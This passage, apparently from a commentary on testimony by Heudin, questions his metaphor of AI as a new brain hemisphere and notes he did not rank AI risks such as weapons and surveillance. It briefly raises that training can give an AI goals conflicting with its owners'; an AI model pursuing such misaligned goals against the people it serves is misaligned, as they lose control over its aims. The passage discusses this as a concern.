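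The metaphor also depends on the new hemisphere sharing its owner's aims. Part of a person's brain has no separate goals that conflict with the rest, but engineers have to give an AI system its goals through training, and they can get those goals wrong. So the metaphor describes the relationship Heudin wanted, but not how to achieve it.

In his evidence, Heudin did not rank weapons, surveillance, bias, misuse or dependence on machines by urgency. He ended by calling ethical reflection "absolutely indispensable" but did not say which questions it should address. Lemaire mentioned killer robots later that day.
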